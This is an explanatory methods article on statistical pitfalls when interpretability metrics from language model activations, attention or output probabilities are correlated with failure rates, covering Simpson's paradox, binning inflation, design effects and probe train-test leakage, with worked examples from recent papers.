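# Statistical pitfalls when internal metrics are correlated with model failure rates

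## How researchers show that an internal metric predicts failure

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Interpretability research uses these recordings to study a model's behaviour. Many interpretability papers report an internal metric, a number that is computed from a model's activations, attention, weights or output probabilities and that rises or falls with the model's chance of failure. The evidence for this relationship is usually a single number, either a correlation coefficient or an AUROC score.

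Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, want to predict hallucinations before the model writes anything, so that a system can decline to answer, fetch documents or pass the question to another model instead of generating a bad answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, would like interpretability to anticipate problems before they show up in behaviour, and argue that it can do so only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. However, a metric's correlation with failure can look predictive for reasons that serve neither purpose.

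### From a prompt to a coefficient

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's activations can be used to predict that the program it is writing will not work. The paper studies diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes. Its procedure follows the same steps as nearly all studies that predict failure from internal metrics.

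1. **Choose a behaviour.** Here, failing the unit tests (small automatic checks) that come with a programming problem.
2. **Sample attempts.** An attempt is one sampled response of one model to one prompt. Sampling is random, so the same prompt yields different programs. For a model called DiffuCoder-7B they drew five attempts at each of 120 problems.
3. **Read activations.** At a given layer they averaged the activations over all tokens of the response, which leaves one long vector per attempt.
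4. **Reduce them to one number.** They took the average vector of the passing attempts and subtracted the average vector of the failing ones. The result is a direction, and an attempt's score is its projection onto that direction. They fitted the direction on some problems and scored attempts at others.
5. **Label the failures.** The unit tests did this. A failure label can also come from an answer key, a human or another model.
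6. **Compute an association.** They kept the 19 problems that DiffuCoder sometimes passed and sometimes failed, 95 attempts in all, and counted how often a passing attempt outscored a failing attempt at the same problem. The answer was 0.842, where guessing gives 0.5.

A score computed only from the model's output probabilities, which takes much less compute, reached 0.838 on the same attempts. Nineteen problems are too few to distinguish this from the 0.842 reached using activations. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.842 comes from the best of many layers, chosen on the same data used to report the score. On another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the activations scored 0.677 and the output probabilities 0.703.

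Some studies use prewritten answers instead of sampling them from the model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave three models true and false answers from four datasets and recorded the activations as the models processed them. The scores were high, from 0.904 to 1.000. But because the models had not written the false answers, the scores measure how well false statements can be recognized, and it remains unclear whether the same signal appears when a model makes its own mistake.

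The metrics themselves come in four main kinds, though many papers mix them:

- A **probe score** is the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained theirs on activations taken after the model had read a question and before it had produced a word of the answer.
- **Token entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens: −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.33 for a 90–10 split. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, followed this and related quantities through a response and summarised the curve by features such as its slope.
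- An **attention pattern** describes which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each attention head departs from spreading its weight evenly, while Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used the tokens on which attention piles up.
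- **Activation geometry** treats a response as a curve through the space of activations, with one point per token. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, counted how many dimensions it takes to capture a fixed share of the curve's variance, and also measured its speed. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses the curve's path length and its net displacement.

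### Models by prompts by attempts

All of these studies draw on data with the same layout. There are some models, each model receives some prompts, and each model makes one or more attempts at each prompt. Every attempt has a metric value and a failure label. An invented example with two of each:

| Model | Prompt | Attempt | Mean token entropy | Failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | no |
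| A | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | yes |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | yes |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | no |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | no |

A failure rate is the share of attempts that failed. Researchers can calculate it at any level, such as for one prompt or for a whole model. For example, if model A fails half the time on prompt 1 and every time on prompt 2, with equal numbers of attempts, its overall failure rate is 75%. Model B, in the same example, has an overall failure rate of 25%.

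The unit of analysis is what each data point represents when the researcher computes the correlation coefficient. The table holds eight attempts but only two prompts and two models, so a correlation across models would have only two data points, however many attempts went into each. A study of entropy can instead treat each token as a point, and another study might use training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, sorted their results into four bins according to how widely a probe's scores ranged, and compared accuracy between the bins. The unit is often hard to find in a paper's methods section, but it is one of the most important details there because it determines what the coefficient describes and how many observations it is based on.

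### Correlation, AUROC and their error bars

When the outcome is a rate, researchers mostly report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the metric, y is the failure rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Suppose five prompts have mean entropies of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and failure rates of 10%, 30%, 20%, 40% and 100%. The numerator is 0.38, of which the last prompt contributes 0.24. The denominator is √(0.40 × 0.50) = 0.447, so r = 0.85.

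Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks, so an extreme value affects the result only through its rank. The entropies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the failure rates 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Only one neighbouring pair is out of order, so ρ = 0.90. Both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

For single attempts the outcome is yes or no, and the usual coefficient is AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random failure above a random success, with ties counting half. The table above has four failures and four successes, which make 16 pairs. The failures at 0.7 and 0.9 each rank above all four successes. The failures at 0.4 and 0.5 each rank above three successes and below the one at 0.6. The failure therefore ranks higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Papers that predict success instead of failure count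 the pairs in which the success ranks higher.

A coefficient from few points is uncertain, and the standard interval for a correlation goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The sampling distribution of r is lopsided near 1 and −1, so one first stretches the scale:

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The standard error of z = artanh(r) is about 1/√(n − 3), where r is the correlation and n is the number of data points. A 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it, and applying tanh to both ends gives the interval for the correlation. For r = 0.85 and n = 5, z is 1.256 and its standard error is 0.707, so the interval for z runs from −0.13 to 2.64 and the interval for the correlation runs from −0.13 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.85 from five points is therefore compatible with no relation at all. The same method works approximately for rank correlation. In both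 cases it assumes that the n points are independent, which they often are not in this literature.

AUROC has a sampling error as well. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, a guide for computational chemists, gives an approximation that needs only the AUROC itself, A, and the numbers of failures and successes:

variance ≈ A²(1 − A)/(1 + A) / failures + A(1 − A)²/(2 − A) / successes

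With an AUC of 0.80 from twenty failed and twenty successful attempts, the standard error is 0.07 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.94. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent.

### Three claims behind one coefficient

Researchers use these coefficients to support at least three different claims: that an attempt is going wrong, that a prompt is hard for the model, and that one model fails more than another. In the invented table, model A has the higher average entropy and fails more, and prompt 2 has higher entropy and more failures than prompt 1. Yet only two of the sixteen pairs behind the AUROC of 0.875 compare attempts by the same model at the same prompt. Entropy ranks one of these pairs correctly and the other incorrectly, so here it is no better than chance at telling a good attempt from a bad one.

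To show that a metric detects when a particular attempt is going wrong, researchers have to compare failed and successful attempts at the same prompt. An AUROC pooled over all attempts is not enough, because it mostly compares attempts at different prompts. With 100 prompts and ten attempts at each, five of which fail, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a failure and a success, and only 2,500 of them (1%) share a prompt.

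With only one attempt per prompt, researchers cannot compare successful and failed attempts at the same prompt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that even a high pooled AUROC then cannot show that the metric carries information about the attempt, because prompt difficulty alone can produce the score. In Bulut's reconstruction of one published result, the AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. Grünefeld and colleagues reach an AUROC of up to 0.807 and suggest that their method could detect errors early in a response. However, they generated only one response per question, by always taking the most likely next token, so their result does not show whether the method detects a response going wrong or a question that was hard to begin with.

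A claim that an attempt *is going* wrong also requires a metric that is available before the attempt ends. Masoomi and colleagues restrict their metric to the first 20% of the tokens and report AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88 for correctness. Meeting this timing requirement does not satisfy the separate requirement for a within-prompt comparison, or vice versa.

Some studies test whether an internal metric predicts a model's failure rate on each prompt. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before the answer begins and compared the predictions with success rates over repeated attempts. Rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.64. Success rates are noisier when they are based on fewer attempts. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five attempts and 7 with fifty. The researchers used fifty attempts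 for their smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, which was expensive to run, so some of the lower correlations for GPT-OSS may reflect noisier rates rather than weaker probes.

Supporting this claim also requires comparing the metric with a predictor that uses only the prompt, since the metric may only reflect what is already apparent from the question. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, where the probe reached 0.64, a predictor based on question length reached 0.27 and one based on the question's words reached 0.47, so the evidence that the probe adds information is its 0.17 lead over the word-based predictor.

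A metric can identify hard prompts well but be poor at identifying which answers to a prompt are wrong. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four certainty scores, all computed from next-token probabilities, on five models. Every score on every model was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, separation of right from wrong answers was close to chance. Identifying hard questions helps an engineer decide where to use more computation, but choosing among several answers to one question requires a signal that differs between those answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a system that uses early certainty to set how many answers to sample and late certainty to weight the vote among them. Compared with sampling a fixed 256 answers per question, the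 system generated 82.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%.

**Predicting which models fail more often.** Each model contributes one data point, as each patient does in a biomarker study. Extra prompts or attempts make that point more precise but don't add new ones. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how well probes read numbers from a model's early layers and how accurately the model compares numbers in words, across a handful of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The interval calculated above for five data points gives a fair idea of how uncertain a correlation from so few models is.

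Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of how far a model shares its internal representations between languages. Across 21 models, they correlated each measure with accuracy (one minus the failure rate) on tasks in other languages after training on English examples. The best measure, which checks how often a token's nearest neighbours in activation space come from other languages, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.96, which is somewhat too narrow because the models come from only five families and models in the same family resemble one another. Holmström and colleagues therefore checked whether the relation held after allowing for model size, within families and on each task. It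 held for this measure but not for the other three. Such checks are needed because bigger and better-trained models differ from weaker ones in nearly every internal property that could be measured. Even a correlation of 0.90 across models doesn't show which prompts a particular model will get wrong.

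## Averaging and binning across prompts

A change in the unit of analysis can change the size of a correlation, and sometimes its sign, even though the data stay the same. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four attempts at each:

| Prompt | Entropy of the four attempts | Failed? | Mean entropy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | yes, no, no, no | 0.25 | 25% |
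| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | yes, yes, no, no | 0.55 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | yes, yes, yes, no | 0.85 | 75% |

Across the three prompts, mean failure rate rises linearly with mean entropy, so r = 1.00. Within each prompt the correlation is negative, because the failed attempts have the lowest entropy. Subtracting each prompt's averages from its attempts gives r = −0.82, while correlating all twelve attempts ignoring prompt gives r = 0.06. An engineer who relied on the 1.00 and picked the lowest-entropy answer to each prompt would pick a failed attempt every time.

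Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a trend that holds inside every group disappears or reverses when someone combines the groups.

### Splitting the covariance

The paradox follows from a simple identity. The numerator of Pearson's r is the covariance of metric and failure, multiplied by the number of attempts. It splits exactly into two parts:

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ(x − x̄_g)(y − ȳ_g) + Σ n_g(x̄_g − x̄)(ȳ_g − ȳ)

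Here x̄_g and ȳ_g are the averages of group g, and n_g is its number of attempts. The first term on the right is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. With failure coded as 1 and success as 0, the table gives 0.10 = −0.50 + 0.60.

A matching identity holds for the correlations:

r_total = η_x η_y · r_between + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) · r_within

η_x² is the share of the metric's variance that lies between groups, and η_y² is the same share for failure. In the table these are 83% and 17%, so the identity reads 0.37 × 1.00 + 0.38 × (−0.82) = 0.06. The correlation between prompts is perfect even though only 17% of the variance in failure lies between prompts. Averaging removed the other 83% before anyone computed the coefficient.

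Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), used a rearrangement of this identity against a habit of sociologists, who often had data only on areas and drew conclusions from them about people. An ecological correlation is a correlation between the averages or percentages of groups. Robinson computed several from the 1930 United States census, which counted about 97 million people aged ten and over:

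| Correlation between | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation changes sign in the second row. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born people, yet areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

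Area percentages cannot show what is true of individuals, because many different populations produce the same percentages. For example, New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals are consistent with any number of the Black residents being illiterate, from none to all 76,000. The actual number was 4,000, which could be found only by counting individuals.

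The coefficients also grow as the areas get larger. Merging states into divisions averages out more of the variation between people, which raised the first correlation from 0.773 to 0.946 even though the population was the same.

A correlation between group averages can have a narrow confidence interval even when the individuals in those groups show almost no correlation. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study that used county data on infant deaths, includes a made-up example in which the averages of four groups correlate at 0.998, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.00, while the sixteen individuals in them correlate at −0.072. The interval may be correct, but it applies only to the correlation between group averages.

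### How binning magnifies a weak correlation

Unlike states and prompts, bins are created by the researcher, who sorts the attempts by their metric, cuts the list into equal parts, and correlates the average metric of each part with its success rate. Binning is useful for plotting because single attempts either succeed or fail, so a plot of them shows very little, while bin averages show the shape of the relation. It becomes a problem when the researcher reports the correlation between the bins as the strength of that relation.

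Suppose there are 750 attempts, half of which succeed, and a normally distributed metric that correlates 0.10 with success. Five equal bins hold 150 attempts each:

| Bin | Mean metric, in standard deviations | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.40 | 43.0% |
| 2 | −0.53 | 47.3% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 57.0% |

Each expected rate is 50% plus 0.10 × 50 percentage points for every standard deviation of the metric. The five rates have a standard deviation of 4.74 points. The observed rates also contain sampling error, which for 150 independent attempts is √(0.5 × 0.5/150), or 4.08 points. The bin averages therefore correlate at roughly

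4.74 / √(4.74² + 4.08²) = 0.76

With 7,500 attempts the expected rates stay exactly where they were, but the sampling error shrinks to 1.29 points and the correlation rises to about 0.96. The metric is no better at predicting an attempt than before. For five bins of m attempts each, the general approximation is

r_bins ≈ √[0.9r² / (0.9r² + 1/m)]

where r is the correlation across attempts and 0.9 is the share of the metric's variance that survives the sorting into five bins. With so few bins, any one experiment can land well above or below this value.

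A binned correlation mostly reflects how smoothly the success rate rises from bin to bin and depends little on how steeply it rises. If the bins are large enough, the correlation will approach 1 whether the success rate rises from 43% to 57% or from 5% to 95%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so 150 attempts at a handful of questions have a sampling error larger than 4.08 points. The coefficient then depends on which questions fall in which bin, and can be high, low or negative for that reason alone.

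Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, computed correlations with and without bins on the same data. The pattern across models and datasets was the same, but the binned values were more extreme. (They also switched from Spearman's coefficient to Pearson's, so binning may not account for all of the difference.)

### Five bins in practice: the deep-thinking ratio

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) base much of their case for a new internal metric, the deep-thinking ratio, on correlations over five bins. The ratio is meant to measure how much effort a model puts into a response. For every token, they convert the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of that token, using the same matrix that the model applies to its last layer. They then measure how far each provisional prediction is from the final one, with a distance that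 is 0 when the two are identical. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if this distance first drops to 0.5 or less in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). The ratio is the share of such tokens in the response.

They tested eight model variants on four benchmarks, with 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. The AIME 2024 mathematics competition has 30 questions, so each variant gave 750 responses, or 150 per bin, as in the example above. The correlation coefficients averaged 0.687 and ranged from −0.657, for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024, to 0.976, for GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

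Fisher's interval for a single coefficient of 0.687 from five points is about −0.50 to 0.98. This interval is only a rough guide, because sorted bins are not a random sample and because Chen and colleagues averaged their statistics over 30 random seeds, which reduces noise in the responses without changing the questions. Still, it is close to the spread of coefficients they found. Five unrelated points would produce a correlation of 0.687 or more about one time in ten.

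Thirty of the 32 coefficients are positive, which would be surprising if the ratio were unrelated to accuracy, even allowing for shared questions and for several variants that are the same model at different settings. But the strength of the relation is unclear. Under the assumptions of the worked example, averaging 150 attempts per bin turns an attempt-level correlation of 0.08 into a binned correlation of 0.687. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, which gives about 990 responses per bin. Its coefficients are the highest in the table, averaging 0.87 against 0.63 on the three mathematics sets. The ratio may work better on science questions, or the higher coefficients may only reflect larger bins. With 990 responses per bin, an attempt-level correlation of 0.06 would be enough to produce a binned correlation of about 0.87.

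The deep-thinking ratio's lead over other metrics is also hard to judge from these coefficients. The best confidence score averaged 0.605. Preferring shorter responses averaged 0.594 and beat the deep-thinking ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations.

Differences in question difficulty can also distort a binned analysis. Chen and colleagues credit theirs to Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), who studied whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length within that question, and averaged accuracy across questions at each rank. Every rank includes every question once, so question difficulty cannot explain a difference in accuracy between ranks. Chen and colleagues describe sorting responses by their ratio but do not mention ranking within questions. If easy questions tend to produce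 high ratios, they will collect in the top bins, and accuracy will rise from bin to bin even if the ratio does not distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Gema and colleagues also plotted accuracy itself, with error bars. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on simple counting questions with five distracting sentences fell from 70% among its shortest responses to 30% among its longest. This is a large effect, and a correlation over five ranks could not have shown its size.

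The deep-thinking data also contain a reversal. Within each of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning settings (low, medium and high), bins with higher ratios were more accurate on all four benchmarks. But when the settings are compared with each other, the higher ones had lower ratios and better accuracy on the two benchmarks that Chen and colleagues plotted. They suggest that a model set to reason for longer spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less revision in each one. They also warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

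Their second experiment, which tests a selection method named Think@n, provides better evidence. For each problem, they sampled 48 responses, kept the 24 with the highest deep-thinking ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among them. Because all 48 responses answer the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems cannot help the selection. On two models and four benchmarks, Think@n matched or beat a vote over all 48 responses in every case, with gains of up to 3.4 percentage points. It also used about half as many tokens.

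A vote over a random half of the responses would have been a useful comparison, since dropping half the voters may reduce accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues did include a vote over the half with the highest self-certainty, a confidence score, and Think@n beat it in seven of eight cases. The margins are small for sets of 30 questions, where one question is worth 3.3 points. Even so, this is a within-prompt test, and it provides support for the metric that the 0.687 cannot.

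### Associations that exist only between groups

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a correlation that vanished within groups was real at the level of the groups rather than spurious. They studied when a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out first. Four models answered the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. The researchers then changed the reasoning, for instance by swapping one word for its opposite, and recorded how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. A large fall means that the answer relied on the reasoning. The outcome is reliance rather than failure, but the same statistics apply.

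On questions that call for factual knowledge, the models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident of their answers. Across the eight language averages, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97. Within languages it averaged −0.01, so in a given language the models relied on their reasoning no more when they were less confident.

That was one favourable combination of measures. Over all 216 combinations that Resck and colleagues tried, the average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. Part of this gap is noise, since eight unrelated points give an average absolute correlation of 0.31. The −0.97 is too strong to dismiss as noise. Fisher's formula gives an interval of about −0.99 to −0.84, although this is too optimistic when a result is picked for its strength.

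Resck and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the models know. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they can recall fewer facts in it and have to work out more answers. The researchers argue that a cause acting on a whole language should produce an association between languages but none between individual answers. This is a fair objection to treating the within-group figure as the true one. But anything else that differs between languages would produce the same pattern, so the argument does not single out their explanation. They acknowledge that with eight languages, they cannot separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effects of script, language family or the way the model splits words into tokens.

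Their stronger argument comes from comparing two kinds of question in the same languages. As training text becomes scarcer, reliance rises for knowledge questions but mostly not for mathematics and logic questions. A property of a language that affects both kinds alike could not cause that difference. They tested the difference by recomputing it for all 40,320 ways of assigning the amounts of text to the eight languages, so the p-value is based on eight languages rather than thousands of answers. For the one-word edits, the difference had the same direction in all four of the stricter subsets they tried but was no longer statistically significant in three.

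The narrow range of confidence in some of the languages may also explain the within-language figure. In English, 93% of answers had a probability above 0.99, and a metric that barely varies within a group is unlikely to correlate with anything there. Under either explanation, the model's confidence would not help someone find the English answers that depend on its reasoning.

Zenn and Geiping found a similar gap between levels for a metric that many systems already use, the probability a model assigns to its whole response. They compared it with correctness on six benchmarks, with up to 500 prompts each:

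- **Across prompts in one benchmark**, more probable responses were usually more often correct. For models trained further to follow instructions the correlation was almost always positive. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500 it was large for nearly every model, and for one model it was close to perfect over ten bins.
- **Across 32 responses to one prompt**, the correlations scattered evenly around zero. Only MATH500 had a positive average.
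- **Across settings of one sampling method**, changing the setting almost always made responses more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

The result for single prompts matters for a common way to improve accuracy, which is to sample several answers and take a vote. Zenn and Geiping found that, with ordinary low-temperature sampling, giving more probable answers more weight often did worse than counting every vote equally. A developer who had looked only at the correlation across prompts would have expected the weighting to help.

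### When a group-level correlation is the right quantity

After Robinson's paper, many epidemiologists came to regard group-level data as inherently inferior. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises this "individualistic primacy", the belief that associations between individuals are always closer to the causal truth. According to Harvard Medical School, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's own census data and concluded that individual correlations cannot explain even individual outcomes unless researchers also consider where people lived.

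The right level of averaging depends on the decision being made. If a company can afford human reviewers for only three of its eight languages, it needs to know how the languages differ, so the relevant correlation is the one across language averages, which has a sample size of eight. A correlation across prompts can help decide which prompts to send to a larger model, but not which of several answers to the same prompt to keep.

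Bins rarely correspond to a decision, except when someone plans to reject every attempt below a cut-off. Even then, the useful figure is the success rate on each side of the cut-off. In the example with 7,500 attempts, the correlation across bins is 0.96, but rejecting the lowest fifth of attempts would raise the success rate only from 50% to just under 52%.

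## Repeated measurements counted as independent evidence

Averaging can distort the size of a correlation. Analysing every attempt or token separately avoids this, but measurements that share a prompt or a response resemble one another. Treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is, and can put near-copies of a probe's test data into its training data.

Suppose a model makes 25 attempts at each of 200 prompts. Although each attempt is a fresh random draw, the study does not have 5,000 independent observations of how the model handles prompts in general. If a prompt is hard, most of its 25 attempts will fail, and the last few failures add little to what the first few showed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychology research that uses language models, accepts that such draws may be independent for a given model and prompt, but warns against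 treating them like answers from different people. Extra attempts give more precise failure rates for these 200 prompts, but a claim about prompts in general needs more prompts.

Token-level datasets are a more extreme case. A 500-token response has one failure label, but a dataset with one row per token repeats it 500 times.

### How much independent evidence there is

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a group are:

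ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The value of ρ is 0 when two attempts at the same prompt are no more alike than attempts at different prompts, and 1 when all attempts at a prompt have the same outcome. It is about 0.5 if, for example, half of the prompts fail 15% of the time and the other half fail 85% of the time.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this quantity to calculate the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. With m attempts per prompt,

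design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. For 25 attempts per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, so the 5,000 attempts carry as much information as 5,000/13, or about 385, independent ones. The standard error is √13, or about 3.6, times what the usual formula gives. For a failure rate of 50%, the 95% interval is ±5.0 percentage points instead of ±1.4.

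Sampling more attempts at the same prompts would barely help, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 200/0.5 = 400. Spreading the same 5,000 attempts over 1,000 prompts, five each, would raise it to 1,667.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without grouping for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage (DROP and RACE-H) or ask the same question in several languages (MGSM). *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each rule. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven models judge the same answers ten times each.

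| Source | Group | Average group size | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, RACE-H | passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Miller, MGSM | question | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Miller, DROP | passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Zhang and Martinez | judged answer | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |

(The values of ρ for Miller's benchmarks follow from the published standard errors if all groups are the same size, which is only roughly true.)

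In *DiagnosticIQ*, accounting for the grouping widened a typical interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and none of the differences between the four closest pairs of top models remained statistically significant. In the judging study, ten verdicts from one judge carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts, because a judge that misreads an answer once usually misreads it again. A majority vote among its verdicts therefore does little to correct a failure label.

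Kish's formula applies to averages such as a failure rate. For a correlation, the dependence of both variables matters, and the design effect is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ_x ρ_y

where ρ_x is the intraclass correlation of the metric and ρ_y is that of failure. A probe that reads only the prompt gives all 25 attempts the same score, so ρ_x = 1 and the design effect is still 13. Suppose its scores correlate with failure at 0.08. With 5,000 independent attempts, Fisher's formula would put the chance of so strong a correlation between unrelated quantities at about one in 70 million. With 385, the chance is about 12%.

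If the metric varies only within prompts, ρ_x is near zero or below and the penalty disappears. Grouping can even improve precision when the comparison is made within each group. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its four models, which all answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out.

### How a probe can pass by recognising the response

Paul Bogdan (2025) showed how strongly the activations at different tokens of a response resemble one another. He recorded the layer 10 activations of a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, at every token of its responses to 50 multiple-choice questions, which gave more than 10,000 examples. He then trained a classifier to identify which response each token came from, using ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The classifier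 was right over 90% of the time, against 2% by chance. Bogdan suspected an error, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

Suppose a researcher uses the same tokens and the same random split to train a probe for correctness. Nearly every response has tokens in both the training and test sets, and all its tokens have the same label. A probe could therefore score well by matching each test token to its response and returning the label that response had in training. If it does this for 90% of test tokens and is right on half of the rest, it will score 95%, even if the labels were assigned at random. A boundary with the "correct" responses on one side is enough for this, and with over a thousand activations per token, some boundary can usually divide 50 clusters in any way.

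*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a leak of this kind. Its probes reached an AUROC near 1.0 even in a control comparison between two models trained on random splits of unrelated data. Near-identical activation vectors were in both the training and test sets of the probes, so the high scores were not evidence of a real difference.

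A common check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the score falls to chance, but this can miss the leak. Shuffling token by token gives tokens from the same response different labels, so recognising the response no longer helps, and the score falls to chance despite the leak. When labels are shuffled between whole responses, the tokens in each response still share a label, so recognising the response still helps and the leak shows up as a score well above chance.

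The same thing can happen with several attempts at one prompt, or with different questions about one subject. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe modelled on Aiersilan's, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. The probe's AUROC on a Llama model was 0.904 with a random split. When all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split, it fell to 0.765 in the paper's table, or 0.730 in its text. The paper also changed from a single test set to cross-validation, so the split may not explain the whole drop. The AUROC of the paper's own detector, which deletes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes, fell by only about 0.01.

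In other studies, the leak is small. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) predicted errors on 1,138 questions about 278 financial documents and found that splitting by question instead of by document raised AUROC by at most 0.03. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) found differences within 0.003 on five models, but its probe detected planted arithmetic errors with an AUROC above 0.98, so a leak could not have raised it much.

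*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two results from its earlier version on whether activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred. One probe read the difference between the two replies, and each pair supplied two rows, one the exact negative of the other. A random split put negatives of training rows into the test set, and the probe scored 84.5%. With both rows of each pair kept on the same side of the split, it scores 61.5%. The leak raised the score here, but a leak can also push a score below chance.

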